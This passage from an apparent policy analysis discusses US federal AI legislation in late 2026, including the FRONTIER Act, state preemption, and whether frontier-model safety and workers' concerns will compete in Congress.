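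Neither of the combined federal bills has passed, but this may not be because they combine the subjects. The moratorium would halt a large industry, and Congress has passed very little on AI of any kind. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described the only plausible action before the election as a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs. On November 9 the Senate voted 73–25 to advance the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The act has "jobs" in its name, but the provisions that Crowell & Moring describe concern federal permits and data centers' effect on electricity bills. If anything is pushing catastrophic risk down Congress's agenda, it is more likely to be electricity than jobs.

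The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, is the clearest test of what lawmakers will trade. A safety group complained that an earlier draft, published in June, did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. It left states free to regulate companies that use AI, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) explains. That could have divided unions from safety groups in the same way as the Great American AI Act.

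After the election, the bill moved in the safety groups' direction. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of the bill, which would leave stricter state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She hadn't released the full text by the end of the month, and Trump could veto the bill. But the theory of trading away predicts that the bill would weaken, and this leading bill on frontier AI became stronger in the first weeks after voters had punished the industry over data centers.

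Such rules also have some Republican support. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, plans to reintroduce a bill that would make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents. He wants the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

Crowell & Moring lists frontier model safety and workers' welfare as separate priorities for the new Congress. Whether they compete may depend on which committees handle them. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming speaker, hasn't ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some future committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their jurisdiction. A single panel could put both subjects in one bill and trade concessions between them, while if separate committees handled them, Congress could pass a law on testing models without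 waiting for a plan on jobs.

That would suit safety groups better than workers. When a moderator asked Mamo how policymakers could answer workers' fears, he said he didn't think they had "a robust policy response" yet. He mentioned training and rules on AI-related layoffs, but doubted that officials could tell which layoffs AI had caused. The FRONTIER Act at least has sponsors from both parties and a text to amend, so in January Congress may leave the accountant's concerns for later.
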